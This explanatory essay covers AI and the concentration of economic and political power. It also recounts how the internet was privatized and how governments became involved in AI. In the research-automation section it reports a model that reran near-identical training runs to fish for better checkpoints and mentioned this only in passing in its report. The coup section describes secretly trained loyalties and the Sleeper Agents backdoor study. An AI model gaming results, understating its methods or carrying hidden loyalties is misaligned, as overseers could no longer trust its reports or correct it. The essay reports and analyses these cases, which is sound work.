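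In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Goldfarb argues that knowledge could instead flow away from the center. He points out that a franchise's headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to market the product and manage suppliers, while the local work is often already in a manual. AI might therefore give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts that only a chain could once afford, which could allow the owner to leave the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they think the center keeps its advantage wherever coordination matters a lot.

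Both can be right about different businesses. An independent restaurant needs little coordination with the restaurant across town, while an airline can't let each airport set its own timetable. Goldfarb also cites Amazon's marketplace, which coordinates millions of sellers who still run their own businesses. That example is mixed, because those sellers have to pay Amazon to be seen, as Wu complains. Similarly, a restaurant owner who leaves the franchise may come to depend on an AI supplier instead.

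The model is about who should own a business's assets, which is a different matter from power over the public. A café manager who loses discretion over her work can look for another job. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think larger and more centralized companies could also gain political influence through lobbying and control over information, but they say the danger depends on whether anyone can hold those companies to account.

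### When AI speeds up its maker's research

An AI developer can also use its models in its own research. Korinek and Vipra thought this loop could end in a monopoly, and Korinek calls it an "intelligence feedback loop" in INET's *Neural Network Effects*. Google's search engine could help its engineers look things up, but it couldn't design its own successor.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this has gone. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. In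 August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. It did none of the work entirely on its own. The exact share is somewhat suspect because Claude was in effect rating itself, but the change in six months is too large to dismiss.

Automating a task doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster. To try to measure the overall effect, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current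 acceleration to AI.

Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. If that is right, the redactions are some evidence that a developer's research methods are worth a lot to its rivals.

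Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling would require AI to speed up researchers by about four to nine times, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and on larger training runs. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she guesses that the current speedup for researchers is around tenfold. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less of the acceleration. A company whose researchers work faster has reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and when he counts that growth separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

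The evidence that AI can do research by itself is much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models hadn't seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated nearly identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints," in its own words, and mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report. A person would have had to check everything, which would offset some of the time saved. Owen and Bye still call recent progress exceptionally fast.

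METR found a similar division in its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months on the original chart, and the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The gains are strongest in work such as coding, where a program can check the result. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models seem to speed up people who already know what to try, but to be much worse at deciding that themselves.

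### Would faster research widen the lead?

A developer's lead in time may not grow when its research gets faster, since its rivals may speed up too. Suppose two developers improve at the same pace, six months apart, and each doubles its pace when its AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level today. Over the next six months, it makes what used to be a year's progress, while the follower reaches the level the leader is at today. Both then move at double speed, so the follower is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled.

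If the pace kept rising, the gap in ability would keep growing even though the delay stayed at six months. The delay would grow only if the follower couldn't get the same help, for instance because it had too little computing power for experiments or the leader kept its best model to itself. The delay would shrink if the follower could rent the leader's model and use it to speed up its own work.

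Rivals have stayed close so far. If Anthropic's research has been running at double speed since October 2025, that has not stopped Google from leading on Arena or OpenAI from winning back business customers. Raschka found an open-weight model only 93 days behind in December 2026. This evidence covers only models the public can use, so the gap between private models could be larger.

Developers might also agree to limit the loop in which AI improves itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that they adopt common limits on their models, based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He also saw drawbacks in the measure, which leaves out everything a model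 gains from later reinforcement learning. An agreement of this kind could keep a leading developer from pulling far ahead, but it would also give the few companies that negotiated it a say in how fast everyone else may advance.

### Power that needs no helpers

Owners and rulers have always needed other people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the staff could take the company's value with them. If AI had been doing most of the research, the same threat would have mattered less.

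Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend this reasoning to whole societies in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They draw on the "resource curse," the theory that governments with large oil revenues neglect their people because they don't depend on them. A government that relies on taxing wages has a reason to build schools and hospitals, and so does a company that needs healthy, educated workers. If AI could do nearly all work for less than people cost, this reason would disappear. Governments could fund themselves from AI as some now do from oil, and ordinary people would have little to bargain with.

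The dependence they describe is real. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024. But Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. Norway had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its people benefited from the discovery. They recommend strengthening such institutions before AI can replace most workers, and developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

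The comparison with oil may not be reliable, because political scientists disagree about the resource curse itself. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally did not make them less democratic. Some oil states may have been authoritarian for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig place *The Intelligence Curse* among the more "casual and speculative" works on the subject, though they share its worry that people may have less reason to invest in education.

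Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. Most produce little for the market, yet democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This shows that people can have political power without being economically useful. But pensioners are a minority with many allies among workers. Nobody knows whether voting rights would survive for long if almost no one's labor were needed.

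Partial automation could also have the opposite effect for a time. If AI does nine-tenths of a job and people do the rest, the few who remain can halt all of it by walking out, just as a few crane operators can close a port. The argument applies fully only once AI can do the last tenth, which METR's results on judgment suggest may be the hardest part to automate.

### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought consider a more abrupt danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power illegally has required the cooperation of many people, including officials, engineers and soldiers. AI could remove this check in several ways. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that others then rely on, and that model might pass the loyalty on to any successors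 it helped to build. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use capabilities nobody else could match to plan and carry out a takeover.

There is some evidence that hidden instructions can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. But a loyalty that had to hold across many unforeseen situations would be much harder to build than a response to a date. It could also be hard to hide, since the public noticed within days when xAI changed Grok's politics.

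A second objection is that AI might refuse to help a would-be dictator. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, and a model trained to obey the law could be a more dependable check than people, since dictators have rarely had trouble finding helpers. But whoever controls the training can change what a model refuses. A dictator who relies on human staff has to persuade or frighten thousands of people, while one successful change to a model could apply to every copy.

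Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models not to assist in coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several parties access to the most capable systems. Wider access would help most against a group with exclusive access, and would help less if every supplier answered to the same government.

### Capability in many hands

AI can also make it easier for people to do without powerful organizations. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. A tenant can have AI read a long lease, and a small newspaper can use it to search a leaked archive that once required many reporters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Sam Altman's prediction of billion-dollar companies with one employee while discussing centralization. Goldfarb replies that such companies could equally be a sign of decentralization,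 because one person could compete with a large corporation.

Goldfarb notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024, which suggests that it is spreading faster than computers or the internet did. He expects that spread to continue only if several models keep competing, and thinks rules that permit open models would help. He also accepts that some capabilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks, are dangerous when many people have them.

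Even with wide access, people who can do more than before may lose ground to opponents who can afford more AI. Suppose a hundred residents fight a plan for a new road, each giving five hours a week, while the construction company spends $10,000 a week on staff at $50 an hour. The residents have 500 hours to the company's 200. If AI can then do the same work for $1 an hour, and the residents raise $500 a week for it, they have 1,000 hours, including their own 500. The company's $10,000 now buys 10,000 hours. The residents can do twice as much as before, but the company outworks them ten to one because their volunteered time no longer makes up for having less money.

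That comparison assumes extra work keeps helping. If a planning inspector reads one report from each side, the company gains little from its last 9,000 hours of work, while the residents may for the first time produce a traffic study as good as the company's. AI should therefore help small groups most where they need to reach a certain standard, as in a court filing or a tax appeal, and large organizations most where the side that does more work wins, as in advertising or AI research.

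## How the US government built the internet and handed it to private firms

Governments also affect how widely people can use a technology. For the internet's first 26 years, the US government paid for its main networks and decided who could connect. In 1995 it closed the national network it had funded and left the business to private companies. Some people credit that handover for the internet's success and others blame it for the later consolidation, so its terms matter when using the internet as a precedent for AI.

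### A network for military research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, built a network called ARPANET so that the researchers it funded could share expensive computers. They sent the first message on October 29, 1969, meaning to type "login," but the system crashed after two letters, according to Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026). ARPA would rather have bought time on a network than run one. According to Tarnoff's *Internet for the People* (2022), the agency offered the working network to AT&T, whose executives refused because they didn't think it would make money.

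Few people could use ARPANET, and the rules limited it to official government business. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), by the law professor Jay Kesan and Rajiv Shah, is the most detailed account of the handover to private firms. It reports that the network had 61 sites in 1979, and that only 15 of the country's 120 university computer science departments had one.

ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in January 1983. Later that year the Defense Department moved 68 of the network's 113 sites to a separate military network, MILNET, and left the other 45 to researchers. Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* (1999) explains that the military wanted tighter control over access. The split also made it easier for a civilian agency to take over the research network later.

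### NSFNET and its ban on commercial traffic

That agency was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. In 1986 it opened NSFNET, a backbone (a long-distance network that joins smaller ones) linking five supercomputer centers. Regional networks connected universities to the backbone, and traffic soon overwhelmed it.

NSF asked for bids to build a faster one in 1987 and received three that it considered technically sound, at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. It took the cheapest, from the computer maker IBM, the telephone company MCI and Merit, a network run by Michigan universities. The price was low because IBM contributed $10 million in equipment and services, the state of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI discounted its lines. So private companies were running much of the public network, partly at their own expense, years before the handover. Kesan and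 Shah put the cost of the NSFNET program at more than $200 million and other public spending on networking at probably more than $2 billion. (Tarnoff credits them with lower estimates, $160 million and $1.6 billion.)

NSF's rules allowed only traffic that supported research and education. The legal database Lexis could serve law students over the backbone, for example, but not Apple's legal department. NSF relied on users to police themselves, and people sent personal email anyway.

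NSF loosened its ban on commercial traffic in stages. In 1988 it let MCI connect its commercial email service as an experiment, reasoning that researchers could then write to more people. A 1992 law allowed commercial traffic as long as it made the network more useful for research and education. Meanwhile, the ban had encouraged companies to build their own backbones, as NSF had expected. In 1991 several of them set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, where they could pass traffic to one another without using NSFNET.

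### How the handover worked

Officials had intended for years to privatize the network. In a federal plan from May 1989, quoted in the Belfer Center's *Commercialization of the Internet*, they expected industry to be able to "supplant the government in supplying these network services." According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, thought the agency's job was to create enough demand to start a commercial industry, and that it would be wrong for the government to compete with that industry afterwards.

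The first attempt went badly. In September 1990, Merit, IBM and MCI created a nonprofit, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone. NSF agreed that ANS could connect paying commercial customers, but didn't tell the public for almost a year. ANS then set up a for-profit subsidiary to sell this access, which no competitor could offer, and refused the standard terms for joining the Commercial Internet Exchange. The head of one competitor told Congress in March 1992 that the arrangement was like "giving a federal park to K-mart." ANS connected to the exchange that June.

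After this, NSF redesigned the network so that no single company would inherit it. It published a draft plan in 1992 and revised the plan after receiving more than 200 pages of comments.

1. In February 1994 NSF chose companies to run four network access points, where any backbone could meet the others and exchange traffic. Sprint got New York, MFS got Washington, Ameritech got Chicago and Pacific Bell got California.
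2. NSF hired MCI to run a separate high-speed network for a small group of researchers.
3. The regional networks had to choose a commercial backbone and buy service from it. They all missed the October 1994 deadline and moved over the next six months.
4. At midnight on April 30, 1995, NSF shut down the old backbone, as NSF (1995) announced two weeks later. In August 1996 it said that it would stop sponsoring the access points too.

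The government handed the internet to private firms when it stopped paying for a service that ran over MCI's lines. It didn't sell the internet to anyone. The firms got free use of technology that the public had paid to develop, and a large group of customers who already depended on the network. ANS sold its own network to America Online for $35 million.

### What NSF did not require

NSF did not require the backbone companies to connect with one another on fair terms, and it set no minimum performance standards for the access points, despite warnings about both. A NASA official wrote that leaving out performance requirements would be "sheer negligence." Mitchell Kapor of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, suggested guaranteeing interconnection through a clause in NSF's contracts, a rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), or a binding agreement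 among the companies.

Interconnection matters most to small networks. Suppose one network has 90% of all users and another has 10%. If they disconnect, the large network's customers can no longer reach 10% of users, while the small network's customers can no longer reach 90% and have a strong reason to switch. The large network can therefore demand payment for staying connected. In 1997 the backbone company UUNET announced that it would stop exchanging traffic with smaller networks for free. By 2000 five companies controlled 80% of the backbone. The access points had become so congested that smaller networks, which depended on them, offered worse service. Sprint's own backbone carried 2.5 billion bits a second, but the fastest connection at the access point it managed carried only 45 million.

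Wolff had knowingly accepted this risk. He told the journalist Gordon Cook that the telephone companies might become dominant, but that "we have laws against anti-competitive behavior." The laws worked to some extent. In 1998 competition authorities made MCI sell its internet business before merging with WorldCom, which owned UUNET, and in 2000 the Justice Department sued to stop WorldCom from buying Sprint. Companies also laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. The price of a connection to a backbone fell from about $1,200 a month per megabit per second in 1998 to about $5 in 2010, according to William Norton, who tracked the market. Kesan and Shah were right that NSF had left small networks exposed, but the five companies could not keep prices high for long.

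The government also passed up a chance to keep part of the network public. Senator Daniel Inouye introduced a bill that would have reserved up to 20% of telecommunications capacity for free use by libraries and other public institutions, and given them money to produce their own programs. Tarnoff blames telephone company lobbying for the bill's defeat. Kesan and Shah list $120,000 in donations from four of the companies to the Democratic Party over two days in December 1992, starting on the day Al Gore said the private sector would build the network. But both parties had already favored private ownership for years, so the donations can't explain much of the policy.

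### Private leadership, with exceptions

In July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which declared that "the private sector must continue to lead." President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow the same principle and to encourage industry to regulate itself where appropriate (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). People usually have this policy in mind when they say the government left the internet alone. The choice had consequences, particularly for privacy, but the government was still intervening in at least three areas.

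The government restricted encryption the most. US export law had long treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies generally couldn't sell mass-market products abroad with keys longer than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values for an attacker to try, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days, using his institution's idle computers. The government also wanted a way to read strongly encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, for which federal agencies would have held spare keys, and the 1997 framework itself promoted products with recoverable keys. The government dropped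 most of the export limits in January 2000.

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which barred courts from treating online services as the publishers of what their users wrote and protected services that removed objectionable material. A site could then host a million new posts a day without legal review of each one. The large platforms later relied heavily on this law, so Congress, as well as markets, contributed to their growth.

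The government also kept control of the naming system, which translates a site's name into its numerical address. NSF had given one company, Network Solutions, the exclusive right to register names ending in .com, and in 1995 let it charge for them. An investor bought Network Solutions that year for $3.9 million, and Kesan and Shah report that it was later worth $21 billion. In January 1998 Jon Postel, a computer scientist who had managed internet addresses since the ARPANET years, persuaded the operators of eight of the system's central servers to take their master list from him instead of Network Solutions. A White House adviser told him to undo the change, and he did. A new nonprofit, ICANN, took over managing names later that year, but the Commerce Department kept overseeing the master list until 2016.

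### Greenstein and Tarnoff on privatization

The economist Shane Greenstein, who wrote *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015), thinks privatization turned out remarkably well. He attributes this to "innovation from the edges," meaning that many people with different ideas about what would sell could try them without asking permission. For example, thousands of internet access companies appeared, many started by people who had run small dial-up bulletin boards. He argues in *Innovation from the Edges* that no telephone monopoly or government planner would have tried so many things.

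Greenstein gives the FCC an important part in this history, so it isn't a case for leaving markets alone. The FCC made telephone companies do business with internet companies when no telephone company was investing in the commercial internet. He also writes in Digitopoly's *Twenty years of the Commercial Internet* (2015) that newcomers succeeded because established companies' attempts to control the competition failed. Luck helped too, since NSF happened to privatize the network just as the web was taking off (Greenstein 2001).

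His evidence is strong for the 1990s but is little help in judging who would hold power later. Kesan and Shah object that his favorable verdict on NSF concerned the thousands of small access companies, not the few backbones they all depended on. The same distinction applies to web search, where many early entrants gave way to Google.

Tarnoff writes that the government gave up the internet's backbone to a handful of corporations "while asking nothing in return," and he blames privatization for the internet's problems today. He is nearly right about the 1995 terms, since NSF asked the backbone companies for almost nothing. But privatization is a less convincing explanation for the dominance of Google and Facebook. Neither company owned a backbone, and backbone service became cheap and competitive while search was consolidating. Public ownership of the network didn't prevent that consolidation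 in France either, where the state held a majority of France Télécom until 2004 and users still chose Google.

Tarnoff, though, objects less to consolidation than to "the market itself," as he puts it in Hendrix's 2022 interview, also titled *Internet for the People*. He argues that Facebook learned to promote inflammatory posts while it was a young company fighting for users, so a dozen competing Facebooks would do little to help. He prefers publicly and cooperatively owned services, and points to more than 900 community broadband networks in the United States that are run this way.

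The 1997 policy supports his case better than the 1995 handover does. It left the protection of personal data largely to the companies collecting it. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that this wasn't working and asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress didn't pass one. Google and Facebook later built their advertising businesses on personal data. Stricter rules might have made those businesses less profitable, though they could also have favored large companies that could afford to comply.

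### How public money produced an open standard

The internet's main protocol came from a military research program and was open for anyone to use. Tarnoff explains that ARPA made its contractors share their source code, so researchers at one university could improve code written at another. The military also wanted a common standard because it needed to connect radio, satellite and telephone networks, and computers from many manufacturers, which no company's private system could do.

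Public money then helped TCP/IP spread. According to Abbate, ARPA set aside $20 million to help computer makers add TCP/IP to their machines. Programmers built it into Unix, an operating system universities could get cheaply. When Dennis Jennings planned NSFNET in 1985, he required TCP/IP, the only nonproprietary protocol available.

Tarnoff's further claim that private owners could never have created such a standard is too strong. In 1980 Xerox and two other companies published the specification for Ethernet, which connects computers within a building. Xerox licensed its patents for a small fee because it wanted others to adopt the technology. But for long-distance networks, the big computer companies mostly promoted their own systems, and AT&T had turned ARPANET down.

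The government also didn't follow one consistent plan. From August 1990, it required federal agencies to buy equipment that supported OSI, a rival set of open standards, and it dropped the requirement only after most users had settled on TCP/IP.

Government funding didn't determine whether the internet would be open or closed. Jennings could have chosen DECnet, and the same public money would have spread a protocol that one company, the Digital Equipment Corporation, controlled.

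## How governments became involved in privately built AI

The US government paid for the internet's main networks before leaving them to private firms. Frontier AI has followed roughly the reverse order, with companies building the models and governments becoming more involved as the models grew more capable. Some people reject the internet precedent because they think the internet grew up without states, whereas states took an interest in AI from the outset. The first claim is false, and whether the second is true depends on when AI began.

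### Public science, private models

Public money paid for much of the science behind AI. The US Navy funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who presented the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. ARPA, which built ARPANET, supported university AI laboratories from the 1960s. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, the Canadian research institute CIFAR used public money to support a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton that kept working on them.

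Governments mostly didn't pay for the models that came out of this research, though. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and a group of investors and researchers founded OpenAI the following year. China came closest to an exception in 2021, when the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led the project, had helped found the company now called Z.ai, so some of what the academy learned probably passed to a private developer.

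In 2017 the US Defense Department hired Google to help analyze drone footage with AI under a program called Project Maven. Thousands of Google employees protested, and the company let the contract lapse. In October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Governments therefore became involved after companies did but before most consumers. The internet, by contrast, had more than two decades of government funding before it reached the general public.

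### Chips and shares

The first chip restrictions applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. The data limit was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a chip for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the Commerce Department stopped considering data exchange speed, so the A800 needed an export license too.

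In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in return for 15% of the revenue. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell its stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%.

Refusing to sell chips to China and charging a fee on those sales affect concentration differently. Refusing keeps computing power in the United States and its allies, which helps American developers stay ahead, but it also gives China a strong reason to develop its own chip suppliers. If those suppliers succeed, the world will have more chipmakers than it would have had without the controls. Allowing sales for a fee lets Chinese developers keep up more easily, leaves them dependent on Nvidia, and gives the US government a financial interest in Nvidia's sales.

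Governments have also bought shares, and the rights attached to them can matter more than their number. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly by converting grants into stock. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed firm bought 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and now runs the chatbot Doubao. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

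### Buying from companies that can refuse

In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, $200 million is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its current pace. The leading AI companies would lose little of their income if the military stopped being a customer, whereas ARPANET's contractors depended on the government for the whole project.

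That independence became important in early 2026, when the department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk," a label that could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic sued. Claude's use surged, so the department failed to isolate the company commercially.

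But the department had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it almost immediately, saying that its contract contained similar limits. Competition among AI companies usually protects customers, because they can leave a supplier that treats them badly. When the customer is an army, competition also means that no single company can hold it to a condition, because if one refuses to help with surveillance, the army needs only one other that will agree. To protect the public, the limit would have to be in a law or in every supplier's contract.

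Procurement can still concentrate AI in a few companies if military work requires security clearances and protected data centers, which a startup may not be able to afford. So far the Defense Department has spread its largest frontier AI awards across four companies, which is better than one, but it already considered all four leaders in the field.

### Testing before release

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order would have become less useful anyway, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

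In 2023, Britain set up the body that became its AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models before release by agreement with their developers. The US equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for early access to their models. Such tests could help a small developer by giving customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar company, but only if governments publish the results, as Britain's institute often does.

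Britain has also built public computers for AI research. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. One training run of 10²⁶ operations would take it about 17 months, even if nobody else used it. Anthropic probably had around 180 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Academics can use public computers of this size to study models and train small ones, but the machines are too small to train a rival to Claude.

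The US government has preferred agreements with AI companies to new rules. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants and says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

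The 2026 accord resembles the Clinton administration's 1997 policy of asking internet companies to regulate themselves. But that policy covered a whole industry, including thousands of new companies, while the accord began with six. As long as the accord stays voluntary, it doesn't burden newcomers. If it became law, six of the largest companies would already have agreed to rules that suited them, and newcomers would have to follow those rules without having helped write them.

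### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. A weakness in the mathematics can make these problems easier to solve. No software maker can repair such a weakness with an update, so everyone who uses the affected method has to switch to another.

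The companies told the US government about the findings first and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when." They have restricted access to the findings, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's newer standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

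Officials had already announced the discoveries on December 2, in notices that were hard to reconcile. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the administration then coordinated their statements to calm people.

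There is a good case for secrecy, because publishing the methods would help attackers before most organizations could switch. But Anthropic did disclose a separate attack, on the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards, on November 30. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that experts said this attack would need an impractical amount of computing, but that it still worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency review group. Outsiders can check that work, but they can't check the December 5 findings and have to rely on two companies and the officials those companies consult.

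The NSA, one of the agencies involved, also has mixed interests, because it protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and the same weakness could help it do both. Other governments know only what Washington chooses to share. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, but countries without such a relationship have only the public statements.

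This advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that "American labs are not the only research labs." On Epoch AI's cyber index, open-weight models were six to seven months behind, about as long as the two companies have given themselves to switch. The lag behind unreleased models is probably longer, and a cyber index may be a poor guide to mathematical discovery. Still, secrecy seems more likely to gain a few months than to keep a permanent lead.

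### China and the talks of 2026

China regulates access to the market more directly. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The service must also uphold "core socialist values." By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services. The state also pays for development. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, and that August the State Council, China's cabinet, included support for open-source AI in a national plan.

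Under China's licensing system, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete near the frontier, and their open-weight models give customers in other countries an alternative to American companies. But the government can order all four to block the same topic. Chinese users can choose among many chatbots but can't avoid censorship by switching, so the market is fairly competitive while political power over it is highly concentrated.

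Rivalry between states can spread AI across countries while concentrating control within each one. Abu Dhabi became another supplier in 2023, when its government's research institute released the weights of Falcon 40B, then among the best open models. A bank in Kenya benefits from having a choice of American, Chinese and Emirati models. It would have less choice if the three governments agreed on binding limits for all their developers.

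The United States and China took a small step toward such cooperation in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account stated that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

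A reporting channel does little to change who controls AI. A binding limit on training could do more, because each government would want to check that the other was complying. Five companies are easier to inspect than fifty, so both governments would have a reason to keep the number of frontier developers small. But a limit would also leave the leading developers less room to pull ahead. The two governments have announced no binding limit so far.

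### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the most detailed recent proposal for government control of frontier AI in the United States. It sets out five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and would restrict Anthropic itself. The proposal goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June asked Congress to make developers publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator.

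1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test frontier models for risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a model's release, and could also stop a company from training it or using it internally.
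3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would have to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. One way is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

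Amodei argues that these have to be legal requirements because the public is at risk if even one company doesn't comply. He wants officials to follow a defined administrative process when they block models, so that they don't make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." He opposes a general pause. He would combine the rules with stronger export controls and a crackdown on distillation to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to be lenient with smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

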